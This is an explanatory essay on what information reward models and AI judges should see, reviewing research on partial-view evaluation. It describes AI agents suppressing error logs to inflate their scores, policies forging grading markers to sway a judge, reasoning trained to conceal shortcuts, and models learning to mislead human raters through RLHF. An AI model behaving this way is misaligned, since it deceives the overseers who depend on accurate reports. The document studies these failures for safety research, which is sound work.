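# What information reward models and AI judges should be allowed to condition on

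## What an evaluator sees and why the choice matters

Companies that build large language models rely on scores to measure how good a model's outputs are. They also use scores to train the model, with an algorithm that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The evaluator that assigns the scores is sometimes a person, but often it is a reward model, an AI judge, or an ordinary program such as a set of software tests. Developers train a reward model to predict how good an output is. An AI judge is a language model with instructions to grade or compare outputs. The model whose outputs are scored is called the policy.

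Anyone setting up an evaluator has to decide what information it sees. Suppose an airline's AI support agent has just told a customer that her ticket is refundable. A judge could read only that message, or also the rest of the conversation, the fare conditions, the customer's account history and the reasoning the agent wrote before answering. A judge that sees too little passes wrong answers because it can't check them. But too much information may lead it to give weight to details unrelated to quality, or to text the agent wrote in its own favour. During training, the agent also learns to influence whatever the score depends on.

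### From output to score

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. A policy is a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching the heater at random, earns more reward for holding the room near 70°F, and after many rounds heats only when the room is cold.

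For a language model the situation is a prompt x and the action is a whole completion y. The evaluator returns one number, r(x, y), and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy, starting model),

where E is the average over prompts and completions, and KL measures how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as. A small β permits more drift in exchange for reward. GRPO, a common algorithm of this kind, has the policy write several responses to the same problem and compares their scores. Responses above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely. If all the scores in a group are equal there is nothing to compare, and by the usual convention, which *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) sets out, the scores then push the policy in no direction at all.

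Testing uses the same steps as training but doesn't update the model. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an evaluation as giving an AI system an input and applying grading logic to its output. Developers run each task several times because outputs vary. Testing and training can use the same grading logic. OpenAI offers the same set of graders for both, according to *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, its guide for customers who train models on their own tasks.

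### What the view can contain

Few evaluators see exactly what the notation r(x, y) implies, which is the whole prompt x and the whole output y. In the mathematics training that *Off-Context GRPO* describes, a program extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with the correct answer and returns 1 or 0. The comparison ignores the reasoning in the response, which may run to pages, and uses the correct answer, which the policy never saw. It is clearer to write the score as r(v), where v is the evaluator's view, meaning everything the evaluator sees when it gives its score.

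For an agent like the airline's, the view could include any of these items:

| Item | Who writes it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last message | The policy | "Yes, you can get a refund" |
| Earlier turns | The user and the policy | The customer's account of what she bought |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | The developer | Rules on when the agent may issue refunds |
| Source documents | Outside authors | The fare conditions |
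| Tool outputs (what programs and websites returned) | Programs, in reply to the policy's calls | The booking system's record of the ticket |
| Chain of thought (reasoning written before or between answers) | The policy | Notes on which fare class applies |
| User profile | The user, or the airline's records | Frequent-flyer status, past complaints |
| Labels | Whoever assembles the judge's prompt | A line naming the model that wrote the reply |
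| Reference answer | The author of the task | The reply an expert would have given |

In practice, a developer decides what the evaluator sees by writing a template. In OpenAI's *Graders*, the manual for a feature that OpenAI is now retiring, the template has slots for fields from the dataset, such as a reference answer, and for the model's output, such as its text or tool calls. The grader has no access to anything the developer leaves out of the template, but it still returns a number from 0 to 1.

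By default, AI judges see little context. In Inspect, the testing framework of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the standard judge gets the original question, the answer and a grading criterion. UK AISI's *Model Grading* lists the conversation history as an option that developers must switch on. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) observe in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that standard judge templates have no place for the system prompt or the tools a system called, and that agent benchmarks mostly score the final outcome.

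For agents, the final outcome may not appear in the text. Anthropic distinguishes an agent's trajectory, the full record of its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results, from the state of the world when the run ends. An agent can end by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A judge that reads only the last message would pass that run, but a program that queries the database would fail it.

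Three questions help decide whether an evaluator should see an item. Does the verdict depend on it? Can the policy change it without doing better work? What is lost if training optimises it?

### Does the verdict depend on it?

Suppose 100 customers ask the airline's agent whether they can have a refund, and it tells them all yes. Seventy hold a refundable fare and thirty do not. A judge that reads only the question and the answer sees the same text all 100 times, so it cannot tell which thirty answers are wrong. It would be right 70 times if it passed every answer, including the wrong ones, and 30 times if it failed every answer. Guessing at random would, on average, give a score between those two. More generally, if a share p of the cases that look identical to an evaluator deserve a pass, it cannot expect to be right about a larger share of them than the greater of p and 1 − p. A judge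 that also had the fare conditions and the ticket record could get all 100 right.

This limit holds however capable the judge is. An evaluator that sees the same thing in two cases must give both the same verdict, or the same odds of each verdict if its verdicts are random. Kumar and colleagues state the corresponding requirement formally. Let w be the material that an output y had to respect, let a(y, w) record whether y is acceptable given w, and let h(w) be the part of w that the evaluator sees. Then h is adequate if h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every output y. In other words, two situations may look the same to the evaluator only if they call for the same verdict on every output.

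The condition is less demanding than it may sound, because an adequate view can leave out everything that doesn't affect the verdict. The judge of the refund answers needs only one clause of the fare conditions and one field of the ticket record. A judge's own knowledge also provides some help, though Kumar and colleagues treat it as a second, partial and unreliable channel. A language model can check a claim about the capital of France without any document, but it needs documents to check a claim about the terms of one customer's ticket.

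Whether a verdict should depend on an item is a separate question from whether it does. The verdict on a refund answer should depend on the fare class but not on the name of the model that wrote the answer, though a judge that reads the name may still respond to it. A developer can test whether an item affects the score by changing only that item in what the judge sees.

An information gap exists when the policy can see something decisive that the evaluator cannot. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a note from the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, uses the example of a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. An evaluator who sees only the footage cannot tell whether the diamond is still there or someone has tampered with the cameras to make it appear so. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses mathematically how this kind of gap biases training when humans giving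 feedback have only a partial view. Training then favours whatever looks best to the human, which in some cases includes behaviour that makes results appear better than they are.

The evaluator can also know more than the policy. *Le Critique* (2026) lists correct answers, grading rubrics and hidden states of the environment as information that is common in training but that the policy can't see. This information makes verdicts more accurate, but using it can also reward the wrong habit. Suppose the airline's agent has no access to the fare conditions, so its honest reply is that it would have to check. A judge that has the correct answer and gives credit only for matching it scores that reply 0, while a flat "yes" scores 0.7 on average, so training would push the agent towards guessing.

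That problem arises when the extra information enters the score. Some training methods instead give it to a critic, a second network that predicts the score a response will get, which helps the algorithm tell good choices from lucky ones. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) gives the critic the reference answer but shows the policy only the prompt. The rationale is that the critic isn't needed after training. *Le Critique* stresses that this doesn't change the training objective. Changing what the evaluator sees, by contrast, can change which behaviour is rewarded.

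### Can the policy change it without doing better work?

An item may be highly informative and still be a poor basis for a score if the policy can produce it at will. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish improvement from gaming when people adapt to a decision rule. In their example, a software company screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and applicants find out and contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, both their scores and their skill rise, which is improvement. If skilled people simply tend to contribute, the extra contributions raise scores without raising skill, which is gaming. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the company can't tell them apart by inspecting it and has to know whether contributing improves skill. Miller and colleagues prove that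 designing a rule that reliably rewards improvement is as hard as working out the causal structure.

They measure the effect of a rule as the average true quality after people respond to it minus the average before, so a positive difference means improvement. A rule based on a symptom of quality rather than a cause can still produce improvement if the easiest way to change the symptom is to improve quality itself. For example, a coding agent can write "all tests pass" just as easily when it is false as when it is true. The log of the test program is better evidence as long as the agent can't edit the tests, since the easiest way to get a clean log is then probably to fix the code. If the agent can edit the tests, it can fake a clean log nearly as easily as it can write the sentence.

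By this standard, the policy fully controls the last message and the chain of thought. It partly controls earlier turns, and it partly controls tool outputs because it chooses which tools to call and with what inputs. It normally has no control over the system prompt, the user's profile or the reference answer.

Text from the policy can also influence the judge directly. UK AISI warns that its graders read material written by the model under test, which might use it to steer its own grade, for example by forging the marker that ends its submission and adding a favourable verdict after it. Inspect's default templates therefore put a random code on every marker. The code is generated after the submission is written, so a forged marker cannot contain it. This protects against forged markers but not against a submission that sways the judge only by being persuasive.

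Reward hacking generally means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses a stricter definition, counting only behaviour that raises the proxy reward (the score used in training) while lowering the true reward (the one the designers would be happy to see optimised). Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace the problem to compression. A score reduces many qualities to one number, so different behaviours, such as giving a valid proof and fabricating one, may earn the same mark. Some hacks exploit information the evaluator lacks, as when a checker of final answers rewards a lucky guess. Others exploit information it has, such as the length of an answer, which a judge can see but may overvalue. Showing the judge everything is therefore not a safe rule, because added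 information can close off hacks that depend on a missing fact but also gives a policy more to exploit.

### What is lost if training optimises it?

A flaw in an evaluator does much more damage in training than in measurement. Suppose the airline's judge passes any answer containing the phrase "I have checked your fare conditions", whether or not it is true, and one answer in a hundred contains it. This inflates the measured pass rate by at most one percentage point. But if the agent is trained on the judge's scores, answers with the phrase score better than similar answers without it, so each update makes the phrase more common. Before long, the phrase may appear in most answers and no longer indicate whether the agent checked anything.

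This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually paraphrased as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. A policy that has over-optimised a score gets better at earning it on both new and old prompts, but the score never quite measured what anyone wanted. Fresh test questions graded by the same judge will therefore not expose the problem. OpenAI recommends comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts, because a model that has hacked the grader gets high scores from the grader and low scores from the experts.

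Showing an item to an evaluator can affect the accuracy of the score, and training on that score can also destroy the item's other uses. The chain of thought is the clearest example, because people read it to find out what a model is doing. Suppose a judge lowers the score whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. The policy can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. The second is often easier, and it leaves people who later read the reasoning without evidence of the shortcut. This is a practical danger, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all had training runs in which the reward reached the model's reasoning. A reference answer carries no comparable risk, because training against it mainly makes that question unusable as a future test.

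A score kept out of the training algorithm can still put some optimisation pressure on a model. Anthropic recommends evaluations partly because they give researchers metrics to optimise against, and a team that tries many versions of a model and keeps the best-scoring one is also optimising, only more slowly. If the team keeps choosing the version whose reasoning looks cleanest to a judge, it may end up with a model that writes clean-looking reasoning, even though training never rewarded that reasoning.

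## An evaluator who reads only the log file

A user asks an AI agent to install the driver for a computer's Nvidia graphics card, and then CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running general calculations on the card. The agent types commands, the computer writes their output to a log file, and a human evaluator reads the log to judge how well the agent did. The agent has some control over what the evaluator sees, because it can add `2>/dev/null` to a command to discard any error messages.

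This example comes from *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Lang, Foote and colleagues, which began the formal theory of evaluators with a partial view. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs. Earlier proofs about RLHF assumed that these people see everything relevant, but often they don't. For example, a ChatGPT user can give an answer a thumbs up without seeing the web pages the model read.

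### What happened and what the evaluator thinks happened

A run of the agent passes through a sequence of states s, and the true return G(s) is the sum of the rewards for those states. Installing the driver adds 1 and installing CUDA adds 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, or 5 + r if the agent also suppressed the error message, where r is how much the user minds the concealment.

The evaluator sees only the log, O(s). From it she forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each run s′ that might have produced that log, and she judges the run by its average return under that belief:

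Ĝ(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all runs s′.

Ĝ is the return the evaluator believes a run earned, and G is the run's true return. The run's overestimation error is max(0, Ĝ − G) and its underestimation error is max(0, G − Ĝ), so at least one is always zero. Averaged over the runs a policy produces, G gives the policy's true score J, Ĝ gives its believed score Ĵ, and the two errors give its average overestimation and underestimation. Because RLHF learns only from the evaluator's choices, with unlimited data it recovers Ĝ, up to a constant, and trains the policy to maximise Ĵ.

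### When hiding errors pays

If the log shows that the driver was installed and contains nothing about CUDA, either the agent stopped there or it tried to install CUDA, failed and suppressed the error. Let h be the probability the evaluator assigns to the hidden failure. One simulation in *When Your AIs Deceive You* sets h to 0.5, r to 1 and the chance of a successful CUDA installation to 0.5. The evaluator then values a driver-only log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

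| What the agent did | What the log contains | True return | Believed return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped after the driver | Driver installed | 1 | −2 |
| Tried CUDA, failed, left the error in | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| Tried CUDA, failed, suppressed the error | Driver installed | −5 | −2 |
| Installed CUDA | Driver installed, CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |

An agent that tries to install CUDA with normal logging gets 11 half the time and −4 the other half. Its average is 3.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly. An agent that suppresses errors averages only 3, but the evaluator estimates 4.5. Stopping after installing the driver is worth 1, but the evaluator estimates −2. Training on these estimates therefore selects the policy that suppresses errors, even though installing with normal logging has the highest true average.

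The two installing policies differ only when CUDA fails, so the threshold comes from comparing a visible failure, worth −4, with a driver-only log, which the evaluator values at 1 − h(5 + r). Hiding wins if the log looks better than the failure, which means

h < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. An evaluator who is 80% sure that the agent is hiding a failure still values the silent log at −3.8 and the honest error report at −4, so her feedback trains the agent to hide failures. If she minds concealment more, she can deter it with less suspicion, and at r = 5 the threshold drops to 50%. Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated evaluator's choices, and the agents switched policies exactly where the formula predicts. These simulations used a small table of rewards and no language model, so they confirm little beyond the algebra.

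Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always help. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the agent should stop after the driver and take its 1 point. If h is 0.9, the evaluator values the driver-only log at −4.4. Trying CUDA openly averages −2.5, in both true value and the evaluator's estimate, while the evaluator values suppressing errors at about −2.9. Training therefore selects an open installation that fails nine times in ten. The agent loses 3.5 points of real value because stopping after the driver would make it look like it was hiding a failure.

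### Why training goes wrong in one of two ways

Lang and colleagues call the behaviour in the first case deceptive inflation. A policy shows it, relative to a reference policy, if its average overestimation error and its believed score are both higher. They call the behaviour in the second case overjustification. A policy shows this if its average underestimation error and its true score are both lower than the reference policy's. Their example is a PhD student who spends all of a weekly hour with a supervisor reviewing last week's work. The supervisor ends up better informed, but the two of them have no time left to plan.

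Their main theorem compares a trained policy that maximises the believed score but not the true one with a truly optimal policy that doesn't maximise the believed score. The trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the optimal policy. The theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation.

The proof is short. For any run, the believed return minus the true return equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Averaged over runs, this gives

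Ĵ − J = average overestimation − average underestimation.

Compared with the optimal policy, the trained policy has a higher Ĵ and a lower J, so the left side is larger. The right side must then be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation together with the higher Ĵ is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with the lower J is called overjustification. The argument doesn't depend on software or logs, or on the policy intending to deceive. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, which depends on the rewards and on the evaluator's beliefs.

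Both failures can occur at once, even if the agent cannot suppress errors. In another example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a numerical library whose installer logs only errors by default. Installing NumPy successfully is worth 5 points, or 4 if the agent turns on a verbose log that the user doesn't want to read, and failure is worth -1. If the installation succeeds half the time, the best policy is to install NumPy quietly, which averages 3 points, including 1 for installing Python. But a log that doesn't mention NumPy could mean that the agent installed it quietly or that it never tried.

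If the evaluator is more than 30% confident that silence means success, training selects an agent that never tries to install NumPy. Below 30%, it selects one that produces a verbose log. At 90% confidence, for example, the agent that never tries appears to have earned 5.5. Training never selects quiet installation, however confident she is, because a success leaves the same log as doing nothing and a failure leaves an error. One short line confirming success would solve the problem, as long as the installer writes it and the agent can't, and adding that line is easier here than changing the evaluator's beliefs.

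### What the model assumes about the evaluator

The theorem allows the belief B to be any probability distribution, though the worked examples assume that the evaluator considers only runs that could have produced the log. But the model uses a specific rule for how she chooses between logs. The probability that she prefers one log to another rises smoothly with the difference in believed return, a standard assumption known as Boltzmann rationality. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't choose this way, and they call the assumption optimistic because they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

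A more important assumption is that the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed while the policy changes. If she knew which policy she was judging and reasoned perfectly, Ĵ would equal J, and she could give correct feedback without reading any log. In the CUDA example, an evaluator who noticed that the agent now suppresses every error would become certain that a driver-only log means a hidden failure. This would raise h above 5/6, and the agent would no longer benefit from hiding errors. The failure therefore occurs only when the evaluator's beliefs lag behind the policy. This seems to describe people who rate isolated outputs from a model still in training better than it describes a developer who audits complete runs throughout training.

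The model also leaves out the agent's own account of its work. The evaluator's observations depend only on the state of the environment, so the theory doesn't cover an agent that tells a user her investments are growing when they are shrinking. An evaluator who reads the agent's messages or chain of thought also has to deal with false reports like this.

### What modelling the evaluator's beliefs can repair

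Part of the error comes from the learning algorithm, which treats the evaluator's choices as if she had seen the whole run. An algorithm given her belief B could instead look for a return function that explains her choices under that belief. Lang and colleagues prove that this identifies the true return function up to a constant and a remainder they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of every change to the return function that can be made by changing the rewards assigned to states without changing the evaluator's expected return for any possible log.

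In the NumPy example the ambiguity is zero, and training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found the quiet installation at both levels of trust. The CUDA example is harder because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator believes that half of all successes used suppression. The true return is 11 with or without suppression, but returns of 111 with suppression and −89 without have the same average and would produce the same feedback, so more feedback on the same logs cannot show which pair is right. A policy trained on the second pair would always suppress errors.

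This ambiguity affected the simulation results. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four settings that Lang and colleagues compared. Training that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck because the ambiguity remained. In the fourth, the setting tabulated above, the resulting policy still hid errors. They also prove that without ambiguity, a small mistake in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. But someone still has to specify those beliefs, and a person reading a log of several thousand lines doesn't assign a probability to every sequence of states that might have produced it.

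*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces those probabilities with a short list of features. The evaluator gives each feature a value, and a run's true return is the sum of each feature's value times the degree to which the run contains it. Her verdict is calculated with the same values, but with the degrees she believes are present. In an early robotics experiment the paper describes, evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved a grasp when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that accounted for this mistake could attribute the approval to grasping, which is what the evaluators thought they had seen.

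Their coding example shows when this works. An evaluator rates blocks of code on four features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block is valid but has a vulnerability she misses, and she sees none in the others. Her ratings then contain no information about how she values vulnerabilities, so even a return function that rewards vulnerabilities can fit her feedback perfectly. If she also rates a valid block with a vulnerability she notices, the difference between her ratings of the two valid blocks is the value she puts on a vulnerability, and the learner can use it to correct the rating she got wrong.

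The evaluator in this example sees all of the code but doesn't fully understand it. The repair also requires the learner to know already that the first block has a vulnerability and that she missed it, which is a lot to require. Lang and Forré relax the requirement for an exact model of her beliefs. A broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of true returns and verdicts that the correct model allows and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, in the hope that human concepts are simple combinations of what it already represents. The suggestion is untested, and a broader model can leave more ambiguity than the exact one.

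### When the agent can ask for a check

If the agent knows something that the evaluator doesn't, it could also tell her. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies this option in a game where only the human knows what she values and only the AI knows whether the action it proposes is safe. The AI can go ahead or ask for oversight. If it asks, the human can let the action proceed or stop it.

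In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket is giving way, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grab is worth 430 to her on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30%, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would allow the grab. She would stop it only if she put the chance above 430/1270, or about 34%.

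Asking carries a penalty of 100. If the operator doesn't treat the request as evidence about the shelf, she will approve the grab anyway, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load probably falls. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is bad, she stops the grab. The robot doesn't know her priorities and assigns a 50% chance to her wanting to stop a dangerous grab. Asking is worthwhile whenever that chance exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. With these numbers, the shared understanding raises the payoff by an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal. Tong uses the term "slab of avoidable harm" for all cases where asking would be worthwhile but the human's prior trust makes a request useless.

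Repetition can shrink the slab. The operator can learn from accidents, since a bad shelf causes a visible accident in 90% of attempts and a sound shelf never does, but she then learns only after a load has fallen. Alternatively, the robot can make a request that she ignores this time but treats as evidence in later rounds. The request is worth making if those later rounds matter enough.

The robot and the operator share the same payoff in this game, so the robot has nothing to gain from raising a false alarm or withholding information. Tong therefore shows that an information gap can cause harm even when the agent shares the human's goal. The result doesn't carry over directly to training, where the evaluator's verdicts shape the policy. If the verdicts penalise requests for help, training will make those requests rarer, including necessary ones.

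### People short of time

An evaluator with access to an agent's full trajectory may still have only a partial view of it, because she may lack the time or capacity to assess it all. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the 2024 theory to agents for this reason.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, models answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two options and giving an argument for the choice. In the other, they wrote programs for algorithmic problems. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from models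 before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced them.

For question answering, the researchers trained one model with a reward model that imitated people's judgements on the same task, and another with a reward model trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two simplest tests. This was meant to imitate human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that people judged correct, counting only questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong.

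| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

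Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The theory calls a rise in both approval and overestimation deceptive inflation. The trained question-answering model defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. One program written by a trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find. As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less.

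These figures are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that they say made the training unrealistic and very easy to hack. They corrected the bugs in one experiment and found no support for the original claims. A commenter on the forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports that Wen defends the set-up as realistic, but the commenter disagrees. The corrected result doesn't show whether the claims hold in the other two experiments, but the table is better read as a record of how people judged the outputs of a faulty training process than as an estimate of what ordinary RLHF does.

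The critics don't reject the theory. Chandna and colleagues write that training on human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people, and that this has already happened in production systems. Experiments with simulated evaluators also provide some evidence, and Lang and Forré describe two of them. In one, an overseer couldn't tell whether a policy had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad), and the policy learned to approach the ghost. In the other, a language model altered a file without the evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator concluded that the model had completed a checklist. In other experiments, researchers withhold a document or an agent's tool outputs from an AI judge.

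## Judges denied the source text or the instructions

A user asks an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieves three passages and replies that the cost can't be determined from them. An AI judge read this reply three times without the passages and found nothing wrong with it each time. When the same judge had the passages, it flagged the reply because the first passage gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly up to $500.

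In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar and colleagues use this example from RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers in which human annotators have marked the errors. The reply would be correct if the passages contained no prices, so a judge that can't see the passages can't tell whether the refusal is justified.

Kumar and colleagues measured how much this matters by running the same judge twice on each item, with the same prompt and settings, and changing only what it could see. Their "blind" judge sees the output and, on some datasets, the question. Their "informed" judge also sees whatever the output had to respect, such as retrieved passages, a news article or the user's instructions. They used seven public datasets that already had human labels or a program for checking answers. None of the seven contains an agent's tool calls. A judge can fail on these datasets by missing an error or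 by raising a false alarm, which means objecting to correct text.

### A stronger judge did not make up for a missing source

The cleanest comparison uses 1,100 claims from the LLM-AggreFact dataset, in which people have labelled whether a document supports each claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged every claim with and without the document. They are scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

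Giving the three judges the document raised their scores from between 0.565 and 0.587 to between 0.775 and 0.795. Opus costs about 17 times as much as Gemini per token read and 10 times as much per token written, yet without the document the judges' scores differed by at most 0.022, roughly a tenth of what the document added. The result was similar on RAGTruth, where the worst judge with the document had a higher F1 score (0.336) than the best judge without it (0.217). F1 combines the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its reported errors that are real.

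Kumar and colleagues describe this as a plateau across a narrow range of judges and don't claim that it is a ceiling.

Much of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. On RAGTruth answers with no errors, the blind judges flagged 73–80% of the text as wrong, and the informed judges flagged 25–57%. So a judge without the source may approve everything, as it did with the house extension, but it may also object to most of what it reads. If a policy were trained on its scores, good answers would often go unrewarded.

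The source doesn't help with every kind of error. Before scoring, Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 categories of error by where the evidence for the error lies. On average, the informed judge found 21 percentage points more of the errors whose evidence lay entirely outside the output, but 10 points fewer of those whose evidence lay entirely inside it. The losses were clearest in translations from English into German and Russian, perhaps because the source text drew the judge's attention to meaning and away from how the translation read. On summaries of long documents, the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge failed to use the evidence it had.

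### Three sentences in place of a whole document

Giving the judge an irrelevant source was worse than giving it none. With no source, the judge found 61% of the marked errors in a set of RAGTruth answers and raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer. With a source of similar length from a different item, it found 76% of the errors, but false alarms rose to 20.9. The judge flagged more overall, and some of the extra flags happened to fall on real errors. With the correct source, it found 92% and raised 7.5 false alarms.

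Irrelevant text did much less damage when the judge also had the true source. Placing the source among ten unrelated documents lowered the share of errors found to 87%. A retrieval system that sometimes fetches the wrong page for the judge is therefore a bigger problem than one that fetches too many pages.

The judge also found nearly as many errors with a small part of the right document as with all of it. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave it only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. Its recall (the share of errors found) was 90.8%, against 92.7% with the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the researchers' preset target, which required false alarms not to rise.

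The 98% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that saw the other 89% of the source, without the relevant sentences, still found 87% of the errors. But its false alarms on correct text nearly tripled. The case for short extracts rests mainly on that difference in false alarms, and it assumes that something can pick out the right sentences.

Two simpler changes also reduced false alarms. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88, while recall fell by half a point. In a related analysis, telling the judge which kinds of defect to look for removed about 3.6 false alarms per error-free answer but didn't help it find more errors. The whole gain in recall there came from giving the judge the source.

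### A correct summary that misled the judge

Many evaluation systems already store a good answer to each question, and giving the judge that answer is easier than giving it the source. Kumar and colleagues tried this by giving a judge a correct, human-written summary of each news article and asking it to find the wrong sentences in an AI summary of the same article.

| What the judge saw besides the AI summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
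| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Human summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and human summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge only the human summary didn't help, and adding the human summary to the article removed most of the article's benefit. Acceptable summaries of the same article can leave out different details. If the AI summary correctly includes a detail that the human summary omits, a judge comparing the two finds no support for it and calls it an error. The article supports such details, but the judge seems to have relied on the human summary even when it had both. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, though they didn't test this explanation. Two repeat runs with the same dataset and judge gave nearly the same scores.

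The effect reversed on questions with a single correct answer. On 500 such questions from HaluEval, a dataset of correct and invented answers, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 when it saw only the question and the answer, 0.852 when it also saw the supporting facts, and 0.919 when it saw the correct answer instead of those facts. Part of the advantage of seeing the correct answer is automatic, because a right answer repeats it and is easy to recognise. These runs tested only how accurately the judge graded answers, but using an answer key in training also affects what the policy learns to do.

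Showing the question to a judge that has no facts to check against can make it flag more correct answers. On HaluEval, the blind judge flagged 54% of correct answers with the question and 20% without it. It may have guessed its own answer and marked down anything that differed. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is tentative.

### Feedback that made the work worse

In the experiments so far, a blind judge's mistakes only made a measurement less accurate. Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when a model acts on those mistakes. They used IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a keyword to include. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, wrote 1,080 responses. A judge reported the defects in each response, the model that wrote the response revised it, and the program counted the requirements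 the new version met. The blind judge saw only the response. In a control condition, the model revised its response without a report.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with Llama on HaluEval questions and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. In the last row of the table, a checker that is always right replaces the judge. On IFEval the checker listed the failed requirements, and on the other two datasets it reported only that an answer was wrong.

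| Feedback before revising | IFEval: requirements met | HaluEval: answers correct | GSM8K: solutions correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (Original responses) | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only "revise" | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Perfect checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, revising with the blind judge's reports was worse than revising with no report. Without a report, the model could still read its instructions, and it fixed 98 requirements and broke 56. With the reports, it fixed 90 and broke 331. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331 as defects, and the model broke the other 146 while editing something else. Further rounds made the responses worse. On a subset of 300, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

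The comparison with a bare request to revise came out differently on the other datasets. On HaluEval, the blind judge and the bare request did about equally badly. On arithmetic, the bare request did far worse, probably because a model with a finished solution has nothing new to consult and starts changing correct answers. Blind feedback from a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also lowered results on all three datasets, although the loss on arithmetic was within the margin of error. When informed, Haiku improved results by 7, 16 and 6 points, so the benefit of informed feedback depends more on the judge than the harm of blind feedback does.

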